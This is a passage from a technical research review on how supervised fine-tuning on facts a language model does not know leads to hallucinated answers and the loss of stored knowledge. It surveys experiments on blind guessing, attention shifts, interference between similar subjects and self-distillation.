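In a real dataset, nobody can be sure that a fact is new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but worried that these would behave differently from real ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues used both real and invented facts in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of them in an extra round of pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 people and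 tested it on the other 1,000.

When unfamiliar people replaced familiar ones in only the birth-year training questions, accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, although the model had learned all the tested birth years beforehand. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by between 0.6 and 3.2 points. With real facts from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell by an average of 36.9% for the type of fact that was unfamiliar in training, 3.3% for the other types in the training file and 6.9% on a separate, broader test. Accuracy probably fell less on the other types than on the broader test because the training file still included known facts of those types.

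Dang and colleagues also found that the overall share of unknown facts is not the best predictor of how much accuracy falls. Accuracy declined slowly when they replaced a small part of the known facts of one type with unknown ones and kept the rest, but it fell sharply when they added the same number of unknown facts and removed the known facts of that type. A small number of unknown facts can therefore do a lot of harm if they are the only examples of their type. The formula fitted to PaLM 2-S would not predict this.

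The model could be learning a habit of guessing on one type of question. If every birth year in the file is unfamiliar, the model does best by guessing a plausible year, but if the file includes a few people it knows, it does better by recalling their real birth years. The familiar examples might instead protect the stored birth years by keeping them in use. Both this experiment and the original measured only the loss of correct answers.

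Training on known facts can also cause such losses. *Gradual Learning* reports that after training on MaybeKnown facts alone, Qwen2-7B no longer gave a correct greedy answer with any prompt for about 9% of the facts that had been HighlyKnown. For LLaMA3-8B, the figure was about 1%.

Models can also become overconfident about unknown facts before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. The models began making overconfident predictions about people they had never encountered as soon as they started to learn facts about individuals. Confident guesses after fine-tuning are therefore not enough to show that fine-tuning caused them.

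### Experiments in which the model can decline

Longer answers show false statements more directly, because they don't require any particular claim and the model can decline to answer. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training on accurate reference texts with training on claims the model generated itself. In one version, a probe on the model's activations selected the generated claims that were probably true. After Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on the openings of Wikipedia biographies, 54.9% of its claims about new people were correct, compared with 76.6% after training on its own filtered claims. It declined to answer at similar rates, 26.9% and 29.3% respectively.

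Much of that gain came from the filter. When Mistral trained on a random selection of its own claims, 53.4% of its claims about new people were correct, no better than after training on Wikipedia. Training on random claims led to higher accuracy than training on the reference texts for plot summaries, but lower accuracy for medical terms. The experiment also did not establish which facts in the reference texts were new to the model, so it is only indirect evidence that training on unknown facts does harm.

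*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) studies LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. After LoRA training on mixtures of Unknown and HighlyKnown facts, models were less able to express uncertainty, and in some cases they favored statistically over-represented answers. A habit of guessing would produce both changes, but the finding concerns LoRA fine-tuning in general and does not show that the Unknown facts were the cause.

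Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested Schulman's scenario of a small model learning from a larger one. They used two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and questions from the TriviaQA trivia dataset. They had each model answer the training questions, then built a training file for each from its answers, replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They fine-tuned the smaller model on either its own file or the larger model's, and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

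The larger model's file led to more wrong answers after each of the five epochs, by 125% on average. Correct answers rose by 11% and "I don't know" replies fell by 16%. After the fifth epoch, the counts were:

| Source of the training file | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 7-billion model itself | 426 | 6,614 | 10,484 |
| The 13-billion model | 1,134 | 7,475 | 8,915 |

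Unlike the accuracy scores for PaLM 2-S, these counts separate wrong answers from abstentions. The share of answers that were wrong rose from about 6% to 13%. The number of wrong answers varied a lot between epochs, from 1,459 after the third to 2,150 after the fourth and 1,134 after the fifth, so the average increase only roughly indicates the size of the effect.

But the larger model's file also contained fewer "I don't know" answers, because that model knew more, as Wee and Baghdadi point out. A model that sees fewer abstentions in training may answer more often, whether or not the answers it sees are new to it. After the fifth epoch, the small model trained on the larger model's file gave 1,569 more answers, 861 correct and 708 wrong. Since many of the extra answers were correct, some of the change was the small model giving answers it had previously withheld.

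The imitation argument predicts that a model will copy how often a better-informed teacher declines to answer, so the difference in abstentions is not evidence against it. But that difference leaves open whether training on unknown answers does any harm beyond making abstention rarer. One could test this by removing "I don't know" examples from the small model's own file until both files contained the same proportion of them. If the larger model's file still produced more wrong answers, the proportion of "I don't know" examples could not explain the difference.

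## What a fine-tuned model says when it cannot recall the answer

Wee and Baghdadi could not separate the effect of new answers from that of fewer abstentions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a hypothesis about what a model says when it has nothing to recall. They kept the number of abstentions the same and changed only which questions had an abstention as the answer.

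### The blind guess

SFT quickly teaches a model to give answers it already associates with the question, but memorizing unfamiliar ones takes much longer. In the meantime, the model can reduce its loss on all the unfamiliar examples at once by learning what their answers tend to be. Kang and colleagues call the best reply of this kind an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σ_{(x, s) ∈ D_unf} L(P(y), s)

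D_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples, each with a question x and a training answer s, and L is the training loss. P is a probability distribution over the possible replies y that must be the same for every question, and argmin picks the P with the lowest total loss. In SFT the loss is −log P(s), so the best guess gives each reply a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar training answers.

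Suppose the training questions are multiple choice, and the answer is B for half of the unfamiliar ones and C for the other half. A model that gives all four letters the same probability has an average loss of log 4, or 1.39, on the unfamiliar questions. It can halve that loss to log 2, or 0.69, by learning to put half its probability on B and half on C, without learning the answer to any particular question.

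Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns this guess from its unfamiliar training examples and falls back on it when a later question is unfamiliar. Kang's earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), reported something similar: a network's predictions often approach a constant as its inputs become less like its training data, and that constant is close to the best prediction possible without seeing any input. Those networks had no pretraining, so the constant reflected everything they had trained on. In a fine-tuned language model, the guess should reflect only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. Changing the answers to only those examples would test this.

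### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. Half the questions in each training file were familiar and half unfamiliar.

In one training file, the answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, only the familiar questions had this even spread, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favored the right letter on new questions that were familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the probabilities of the model trained on the first file approached an even split over all four letters, while those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C, even when the right answer was A or D.

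For the abstention experiment, they used TriviaQA and sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model. A question was unfamiliar if more than six of the answers were wrong. This is a much looser test than the one Gekhman and colleagues used, in which one correct answer out of 170 keeps a fact out of the Unknown category. Some of Kang's unfamiliar questions were therefore ones the model could answer almost half the time. The three training files differed only in their answers:

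| Answers to familiar questions | Answers to unfamiliar questions | Replies to new questions as they became less familiar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | More and more wrong answers |
| Correct | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| Correct, or "I don't know" at random | Correct, or "I don't know" at random | No change in the tendency to say "I don't know" |

The third file, the control, had the same proportion of "I don't know" answers as the second, but they were assigned to questions at random. Only the second model declined more often as questions became less familiar, so the number of abstentions in the training file cannot alone explain the difference.

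The second model did this on questions it had not seen in training, so it can't simply have memorized which ones to decline. Something in the network must differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the model can learn to base its reply on that difference when the training answers make this useful. The difference might be a direct sign that no answer is stored, or something cruder, such as how obscure a name looks.

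Kang and colleagues also saw that models trained with rewards instead of fixed answers fell back on the best blind guess. In the 2025 version of their paper, they repeated the TriviaQA experiments with another model, Mistral 7B, and found the same pattern. They note that their hypothesis covers only questions that are entirely unfamiliar to the model, while many real questions are partly familiar.

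### Two versions of the misreporting policy

A model that invents a county for an obscure town could have learned either of two habits. It may answer every question without using any information it has about whether it knows the answer. Or it may use unfamiliarity as a cue, so that it recalls the answer when a question is familiar and makes one up when it is not.

The second habit, fabricating only when a question is unfamiliar, should be easier to correct, although it sounds worse. The internal signal already controls the reply, so a developer only has to change what it triggers, from a made-up county to "I don't know". A model with the first habit, guessing in general, still has to learn to use the signal. The second habit should also leave the model's known answers unchanged, while the first could override some of them.

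Kang's hypothesis describes the second habit, since the model guesses only when a question is unfamiliar. The TriviaQA control shows that a model can learn to answer differently depending on whether a question is familiar, but its fine-tuning data gave unfamiliar questions a different sort of answer. In ordinary SFT every question has a substantive answer, so the training doesn't teach the model to use familiarity when deciding whether to reply.

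On MMLU, the second model favored B and C mainly when it didn't know the answer. This pattern could come from a fixed preference for those letters, though it looks like better evidence that models guess in response to not knowing. Suppose training makes B and C each 20 times as likely as before, relative to A and D, on every question. When the model knows nothing, it gives B and C about 48% each. When its knowledge makes A 400 times as likely as any other letter, it still gives A about 91%. The same preference therefore has a large effect only when the model knows little about the answer.

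The second TriviaQA model probably learned more than a fixed preference for saying "I don't know." The third model learned to say it just as often in training, and its tendency to do so stayed flat.

### How blind the guess is

Real fabrications draw on the question, unlike the guess in Kang's formula, which ignores it. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles about films and books. When they asked the model for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, it described a small yellow dog called Sam who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model took "Sam" from the title and filled in the rest with details that would suit many children's stories. Its replies were about as detailed for unfamiliar titles as for familiar ones, but less accurate. Overall, 45% of the facts in its plot summaries were true.

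When a fine-tuned model cannot recall an answer, some of what it says probably comes from the answers to other training questions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that during supervised fine-tuning, a model gives steadily more probability to the responses to other training questions, although they gain more slowly than the correct response. It compares this to hallucinations in which a model reuses a phrase that fit a different context.

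A blind guess should also be well calibrated, because it gives each answer a probability that matches how common that answer is. But the small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained from scratch were overconfident about people they had never encountered, though less confident than about people they knew. This is only weak evidence against Kang's hypothesis, because the models had not yet been fine-tuned and so had no unfamiliar fine-tuning examples to learn a guess from. Fine-tuning them on new people corrected the overconfidence, but only after many training steps.

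### Losing sight of the subject

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, explain how a model could learn to use some parts of a question and neglect others. The question "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" has a subject, Edwin Wallock, and a relation, occupation. The name lets the model retrieve whatever it has stored about Wallock. The rest of the wording leads only to common occupations, such as "actor".

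Language models combine such sources through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. Ghosal and colleagues analyze a network with a single layer, where the score of each possible answer is

score = Att_s × (support from the subject) + Att_r × (support from the wording)

The two weights, Att_s and Att_r, add up to 1. A fact's salience is the support that its subject gives to the right answer, and it grows with the number of times the fact appeared in pretraining.

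Suppose the wording favors "actor" over "politician" by 3 points. A famous politician's name gives "politician" 8 points, an obscure one's gives it 4, and neither name gives "actor" any. If the name and the wording each have a weight of 0.5, the model answers "politician" for both, by 4 to 1.5 and by 2 to 1.5. If the weight on the name drops to 0.3 and the weight on the wording rises to 0.7, the model still answers "politician" for the famous one, by 2.4 to 2.1, but answers "actor" for the obscure one, by 2.1 to 1.2. The model's stored knowledge about the obscure politician has not changed. Ghosal and colleagues prove that in their network a shift in attention alone can turn perfect recall into errors, and they call the unused facts hidden knowledge.

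Fine-tuning can cause this shift because each training step changes the attention in proportion to s_rel − p_rel, where s_rel and p_rel measure how strongly the subject and the wording, respectively, point toward the correction that the model's prediction needs. If the model knows the subject well, the subject usually points there more strongly and gains weight. If it barely knows Wallock, the wording points more strongly toward "actor" and gains weight instead. This change applies to every question with the same wording, so training on Wallock also makes the model attend less to other people's names.

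In a simulation, fine-tuning on the least common facts led to accuracy about 10% lower than fine-tuning on the most common ones, even though every fact had appeared in pretraining. More pretraining narrowed the gap.

To test the idea in a real model, Ghosal and colleagues took questions about countries, sports and occupations from the PopQA dataset. For training, they kept only questions whose answers were USA, soccer or actor, and split them into one file about more popular subjects, such as Vanessa Angel, and another about less popular ones, such as Edwin Wallock. The test used only questions with other answers, so a model that always gave one of the three training answers would score zero.

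Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. The two models did about equally well on the best-known test subjects, and the difference appeared on less popular ones, as the theory predicts. In Llama 2 7B, training on obscure subjects also greatly reduced attention to the subject's name beyond the first few layers. But even the model trained on obscure subjects did better than the base model, which scored 20.1%. It still used names, even though its training file contained only three different answers.

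Under this theory, a generic answer competes with the stored one on every question and wins when the stored fact is too weak, so the model could guess even when nothing marks the question as unfamiliar. The loss of known facts fits this general habit of guessing better than a habit triggered by unfamiliar questions.

When Gekhman and colleagues trained their model only on Unknown facts, its accuracy between early stopping and convergence fell by a relative 42% on HighlyKnown questions and 31% on MaybeKnown ones. This fits the theory poorly, because accuracy should have fallen more on the weaker facts. Lucky guesses may have kept the MaybeKnown score from falling further, but some of the HighlyKnown losses may have had another cause.

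### What changes inside the model

In the experiment with invented people, Dang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention to a person's name as the model produced the first part of the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. Like accuracy, attention to names fell as the share of unfamiliar people in one type of training question rose, and it fell faster when the file included no familiar people for that type. Training on familiar people increased attention to names.

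Dang and colleagues tested whether the change in attention causes the errors by repeating the training with a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its original values. Accuracy then fell much less, both on the type of fact that was unfamiliar in training and on a separate test with real facts. On the real facts, however, attention to names fell even further than without the penalty, so it can't be the whole explanation. The penalty also restrains training in general, which might protect stored facts in other ways.

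A second intervention gives better evidence that the lost answers are still in the model. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar people first and added familiar people at the end. When the familiar people made up 20% of the data, accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained only on familiar people. Accuracy was lower when the same examples were shuffled together. The late examples did not include the people in the test, so the model was not relearning their details. Accuracy also recovered substantially on a type of fact that was missing from the late examples.

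These effects also occur in larger models. When one type of fact was entirely unfamiliar in training, Qwen2.5-32B lost 74% of its accuracy on that type and 2.6% on the others. Dang and colleagues also found losses when they presented their questions and answers as pretraining text instead of using SFT, which weakens the objection to Goldberg that fine-tuning is harmless because it is just more pretraining. The losses were mild with few parameter updates. But with one example per update instead of 16, accuracy on birth years was 41.9% if the people in the text were familiar and 1.9% if their birth years were new.

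Dang and colleagues also used tasks that require a step of reasoning, such as whether a person's birth year is odd. They trained the model on one task with unfamiliar people, then tested it on familiar people with the question changed in either wording or meaning. For example, asking whether the year is even changes the meaning but almost none of the words.

| Test question compared with the training question | Shared words | Loss of accuracy |
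| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 97% | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different wording | 52% | 5.9% |

The damage depended much more on the question's wording than on its meaning. The results look more like habits triggered by particular phrases, as Ghosal's theory predicts, than a general policy of answering regardless of what the model knows. Under a general policy, rephrasing the question should have made little difference. Such habits may also explain why training on the locations of towns does some harm to answers about founders, since both involve short questions made up of a name and a few stock words.

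Zucchet and colleagues, however, found that attention patterns changed little when they fine-tuned their models on new people, even though accuracy on the old ones collapsed. They reproduced the collapse in a toy network without attention and concluded that the new facts had corrupted the stored ones. Kaplan and colleagues also attribute the losses to interference. But the fine-tuning texts Zucchet and colleagues used were biographies in the same format as the pretraining texts, so there was no new question wording to draw the models' attention away from the names. Fine-tuning may both shift attention and corrupt stored facts, in proportions that depend on the training data.

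### Whether the model believes its answer

Dang's reasoning tasks provide some evidence that fine-tuning on unfamiliar people does not give a model new false beliefs. One task asks for the odd-numbered letters in the name of a person's college major, and another asks which academic field the major belongs to. When the training examples for the letter task used unfamiliar people, accuracy on that task fell from 70.7% to 14.1% for people the model knew. Accuracy on the field task was 79.0%, slightly higher than the 77.3% reached when all the people in the training examples were familiar.

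Both tasks require the model to recall the same major. If it had learned that a dentistry student had studied law, it should have got the field wrong too. Guessing among ten fields can't explain a score of 79%. The majors were therefore still in the model, and it used them for one question but not the other. That rules out erasure in this case, as well as a wrong major that the model had learned and applied consistently.

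The model had learned about these people, though. If it never learned about a town, there is no stored fact to compare with its reply, so it is harder to tell whether the county it names is a guess or a belief. Nobody would say that the MMLU model believed the answer was B, because it split its probability between B and C. But a user who sees only one reply can't tell whether the model gave other replies almost as much probability.

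Repeating the question helps only a little in detecting guesses. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten replies per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on a reading-comprehension dataset, and in about 12% of the hallucinations all ten were identical. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) varies the wording instead, and counts an answer about a little-known subject as guesswork if it appears among the model's top three predictions for only one phrasing. A model that ignores names and answers "actor" to every question about occupation would look consistent on both tests, even though its answer about Edwin Wallock would not depend on anything it had learned about him.

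A model with hidden knowledge may have stored that someone is a politician but still answer "actor". This answer contradicts a stored fact, but whether it contradicts a belief depends on whether a stored fact counts as one when the model doesn't use it to answer. Researchers could test whether the fact affects other answers by asking, in a separate conversation, whether the person ever held public office. The conversation has to be separate because a model that has just called someone an actor will tend to give a next answer that fits.

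## Whether new facts damage old ones

A model that has learned to guess may stop giving answers it still has stored. It could also lose answers without learning to guess, because storing a new fact changes parameters that old facts depend on. A third possibility is that new facts displace old ones when a model runs out of capacity. Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations against each other by keeping the question the same and varying the number of new names and what they looked like.

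### A million invented places

Each new fact gave the country of an invented place, so Qwen2.5-1.5B could not have known it. Some training files used names built from fragments of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Kaplan and colleagues paired each place with a random real country, kept the countries about equally common, and trained models on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 of these facts. They then tested the models on real places whose countries the base model had named reliably.

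The models learned all the new facts in both conditions. With name-like places, accuracy on the real places fell several points from its peak even with the smallest files, and 39 points with a million new facts. With random identifiers, it fell 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

Training on names caused much more forgetting than training on identifiers, though both files contained only confident answers to questions the model could not have answered, with the same wording and the same countries. With a million name-like places, forgetting was 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels. With identifiers, it was about 4 points in all three cases. If training on unknown facts simply taught the model to answer whether or not it knows, the identifiers should have done as much harm as the names.

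Kaplan and colleagues also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two fragments of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how similar each kind was to real cities inside the base model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They then trained a model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

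| Invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Forgetting (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more the new places resembled real cities, the more the model forgot about real places. The similarities come from the base model, so fine-tuning cannot have produced them.

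The model learned a million identifiers and forgot almost nothing, which is also evidence against the idea that it loses old facts simply because it runs out of room. But the experiment probably used only a small part of the model's capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would be at least 3 billion bits for this model. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million facts need fewer than 8 million bits.

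Capacity does matter when a model has little of it left. Marek and colleagues pretrained two copies of a tiny model on English and Spanish, one on 850 times as much text as the other, and then fine-tuned both on more Spanish. During fine-tuning, they penalized changes in each model's predictions on text it had generated itself. The copy with less pretraining improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the other got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish.

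The results with invented places do not exclude a narrower habit, in which the model learns to guess when a name looks like an unfamiliar city. This habit might spread to real cities in proportion to their resemblance to the invented ones. Random identifiers look so different from city names that the model could easily confine its guessing to them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a habit of guessing whatever the name than against one that depends on the name. The wrong answers might show whether guessing or interference is responsible. If interference makes the model give the wrong country for Milan, that country should tend to be one the training file assigned to invented places with similar representations, whereas a guess should not depend on those assignments.

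### How a fact about Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a single table of numbers W that links subjects to answers. Each subject x has a key k_x, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer y has a direction u_y. The model's score for an answer is

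s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

and it gives the answer with the highest score. For Milan, "Italy" should score higher than "Greece".

Suppose a developer now trains the model to say that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step changes W by

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives those answers for Bergadena. The step raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena. But Milan's score comes from the same table, so it changes too:

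change in s_Greece(Milan) = η ⟨u_Greece, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

Angle brackets mean multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The first factor depends on the answers and gives the strength of the push toward Greece. It shrinks as the model learns the new fact, because ū approaches u_Greece. The second factor, the overlap between the two subjects' keys, determines how much of the push reaches Milan.

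Suppose the keys have length 1 and a training step raises Bergadena's score for "Greece" by 0.10. The step also raises Milan's score for "Greece", by 0.07 if the two cities' keys have an overlap of 0.7 and by 0.002 if the overlap is 0.02. If "Italy" leads by 2 points for Milan, neither increase changes the answer. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy only when the effects of many new facts add up to more than that lead.

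The pushes partly cancel because the new places belong to different countries. The remainder behaves like a random fluctuation whose typical size grows with the overlap times the square root of the number of new facts, so a hundred times as many facts should make it about ten times larger. The model should also lose a fact more easily if the correct answer had only a small lead to begin with, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did lose more of the answers it had known less reliably.

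This account predicts the order of the four rows in the table, but it fits the results less well when both the overlap and the number of facts change. If the measured similarities were the overlaps, the fluctuation should be proportional to 0.45 × 1,000, or 450, for a million identifiers and to 0.71 × 100, or 71, for ten thousand name-like places. Yet the identifiers caused at most about 4 points of forgetting, and the places caused 10.3.

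The measured similarities probably include something that all the subjects share and that does little harm here. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative and use it only to predict orderings. Their derivation assumes that no two new facts have the same answer and that the keys stay fixed during training. Neither assumption held in the experiment.

### Training on facts without storing them

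Another of their experiments separates exposure to unknown facts from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues went back to their training file of known and unknown real facts but updated only some of the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one run they updated only the attention layers. In another they updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and which earlier research had linked to stored facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct after training:

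| Parameters updated | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Known facts left out of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with no unknown facts in the file | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

The attention-only model was trained on the same unknown questions and confident answers as the standard model. It learned almost none of those answers and kept nearly all of its old ones. Either it did not pick up a habit of guessing, or the habit did not stop it from recalling its old answers. Either way, exposure to confident answers to unknown questions cannot by itself explain the 15 points the standard model lost from its peak of 93%.

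Updating smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between. When one part was updated, the model learned 8.6% of the unknown facts and kept 91.8% accuracy on the facts left out of training. When another was updated, it learned 24.2% and kept 88.3%. The model therefore forgot more as it stored more new facts.

These results fit poorly with the theory that fine-tuning causes damage by drawing attention away from names. The attention layers could have changed in that way, but accuracy was only 2.7 points lower than after training on known facts alone. The known facts in the file may have kept attention on the names, as they seemed to in the experiments by Dang and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues also report this result inconsistently, since they state in an appendix that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting.

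### Learning new facts while keeping old answers

Freezing the feed-forward layers is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as its teacher. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then continued with the mixed file, using the loss

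L = L_task + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for each next word have moved from the saved copy's, and λ sets how heavily to penalize that movement. The model can still learn that an unfamiliar town is in Greece, but changing its other predictions increases the loss.

With this penalty, accuracy on known facts left out of training ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak. Under standard training, it fell about 15 points. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts with the penalty. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed within 2 to 3 points of the level reached by training on known facts alone.

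Keeping the parameters themselves close to their old values worked much less well. Kaplan and colleagues tried several such methods, and the best left accuracy at 83.4%. This may be because, as in the associative memory, a limit on the total change in W restricts all changes of the same size equally, whether they alter the answer for Milan or affect no stored fact.

Kaplan and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations before and after training on 10,000 invented places. In a middle layer, the representations of real places moved by about 5% on a cosine measure when the invented places had random identifiers, and by about 11% when they had name-like ones. With self-distillation, the movement for name-like places was about 5%. They attribute the 5% common to all three cases to learning the question format, and the rest to interference.

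The success of self-distillation is limited evidence for interference, because a penalty on changes in the model's answers would also discourage a new habit of guessing. The movement of the representations is stronger evidence, because it tracks how closely the new names resemble the old ones.

To see whether these methods help with ordinary training data, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Another language model picked out the examples that contained facts and turned them into short questions. The test used 229 questions that the base model could answer reliably and that were not among the training examples:

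| Training method | Correct answers after training (%) | Replies preferred over reference replies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 82.0 | 38.8 |
| Standard SFT | 79.5 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | 52.3 |
| Attention layers only | 86.0 | 47.2 |

Accuracy under standard SFT peaked at 86.9% after three epochs, then fell by 7.4 points, or 17 of 229 answers. The final score was only about 6 answers below the base model's. Accuracy also fell in the controlled experiments, but the effect here is small. No comparison run left out the unfamiliar facts, so other features of the Alpaca data may have caused some of the decline.

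### Losses that come before the learning

In the experiments with real facts, old answers disappeared gradually as the model learned new ones. Zucchet and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on invented biographies lost old answers much faster. Their main model had 44 million parameters and learned six details about each of 64,000 people, including a birthplace, an employer and a university. It learned in three stages. It first learned only how common each answer was. Its performance then stalled while it developed the attention patterns needed to look people up by name. It began to learn about individuals only after those patterns had formed.

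The overconfident errors began at the same point. For people who weren't in its training data, the model's predictions became worse than those of an ideal model based only on how common each answer was. The model could now tell people apart by name, and it responded to an unfamiliar name as if that name indicated a particular birthplace.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The drop was larger with more new people. Mixing some of the original biographies back in helped only partly. When they instead fine-tuned a model on people it had seen only rarely in pretraining, performance did not collapse in this way, and its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

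A new habit of asserting facts is unlikely to explain the collapse, because every sentence in the pretraining biographies already stated a fact with confidence, and the fine-tuning biographies had the same form. Zucchet and colleagues also built an attention-free network that learned 8,192 key-value pairs and then rapidly lost them when trained on new pairs. This supports their view that new facts corrupt stored ones.

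But recall of old facts can partly recover during further training on new people, which should not happen if the facts were destroyed within a few hundred steps. Palit, Draye and colleagues, including Zucchet, observed this in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). They pretrained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other details came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details came only from B's lists. Recall of group A, whose members never appeared in the fine-tuning data, collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then began a slow decline.

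Palit and colleagues explain this with another associative memory, in which each key has a shared part and an individual part:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The vector μ is the same for every subject, e_i belongs to subject i alone, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The individual parts e_i are nearly unrelated, so the overlap between any two keys is close to α. Learning a new fact therefore shifts the predictions for all the old ones in roughly the same way. If the new answers all come from one list, these shifts add up and push every prediction toward that list. The model then stops giving the right answers for people in group A, although it still stores the differences between them.

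If the new answers come from both lists, the movements largely cancel. This may also explain why a million random identifiers did so little harm, even though their similarity to real cities was 0.45. Kaplan and colleagues spread the new places evenly over the countries, so a push through the features all places share would not have favored any one country.

The recovery depends on normalization, a step in the network that keeps the size of a representation fixed. When the shared movement grows, the individual parts must shrink. At first this shrinking helps with the new people, because the model's predictions from their names are confidently wrong. Once the model has learned who they are, the shared movement makes its predictions worse, and further training reverses it. The individual parts then regain their influence, both for the new people and for those the model learned about earlier.

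Before the reversal, the model comes close to guessing blindly, relying less on the name and more on which answers are common among the new facts. A behavioral account and an interference account can therefore describe the same change. The model is guessing, in that its answer hardly depends on the person, but it has not learned to check whether it knows someone. It guesses about familiar people too, because the update reaches every key.

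Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the average change in the model's answer scores across group A. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They attribute that decline to changes specific to individual facts, which build up as training continues.

The forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured looks more like this slow decline. In their experiment with name-like places, the representations of real places shifted relative to one another rather than all together. Because the countries were evenly spread, any shift common to all the places would have mostly cancelled out, leaving the damage caused by resemblance between particular places.

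### Damage to unrelated kinds of fact

Gekhman and colleagues found that their model also became less accurate on kinds of fact that were absent from the fine-tuning data, which they took as a sign that it had learned to give unfounded answers. Interference between similar subjects does not obviously explain this decline, because recalling who founded an organization seems unlikely to depend much on where a small town is.

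A shared movement is a better explanation. Palit and colleagues tested it in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on real text. They trained the model on new facts about people or products and tracked a varied set of general facts it already knew. No new answer began the same way as any tracked answer. Even so, the model lost many of the tracked facts while it could still recall almost none of the new ones.

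The old answers returned as training continued when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they were the manufacturers of real products, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that the product names hinted at the answers, as the name of a car suggests a carmaker, so the shared movement remained useful and training never reversed it. They caution that the two sets of facts differed in other ways.

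Most of those old answers were still in the model. For each table of parameters, Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction of change that fine-tuning had produced. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size restored none. The edit also made the model lose some new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model did when its accuracy on new facts was the same.

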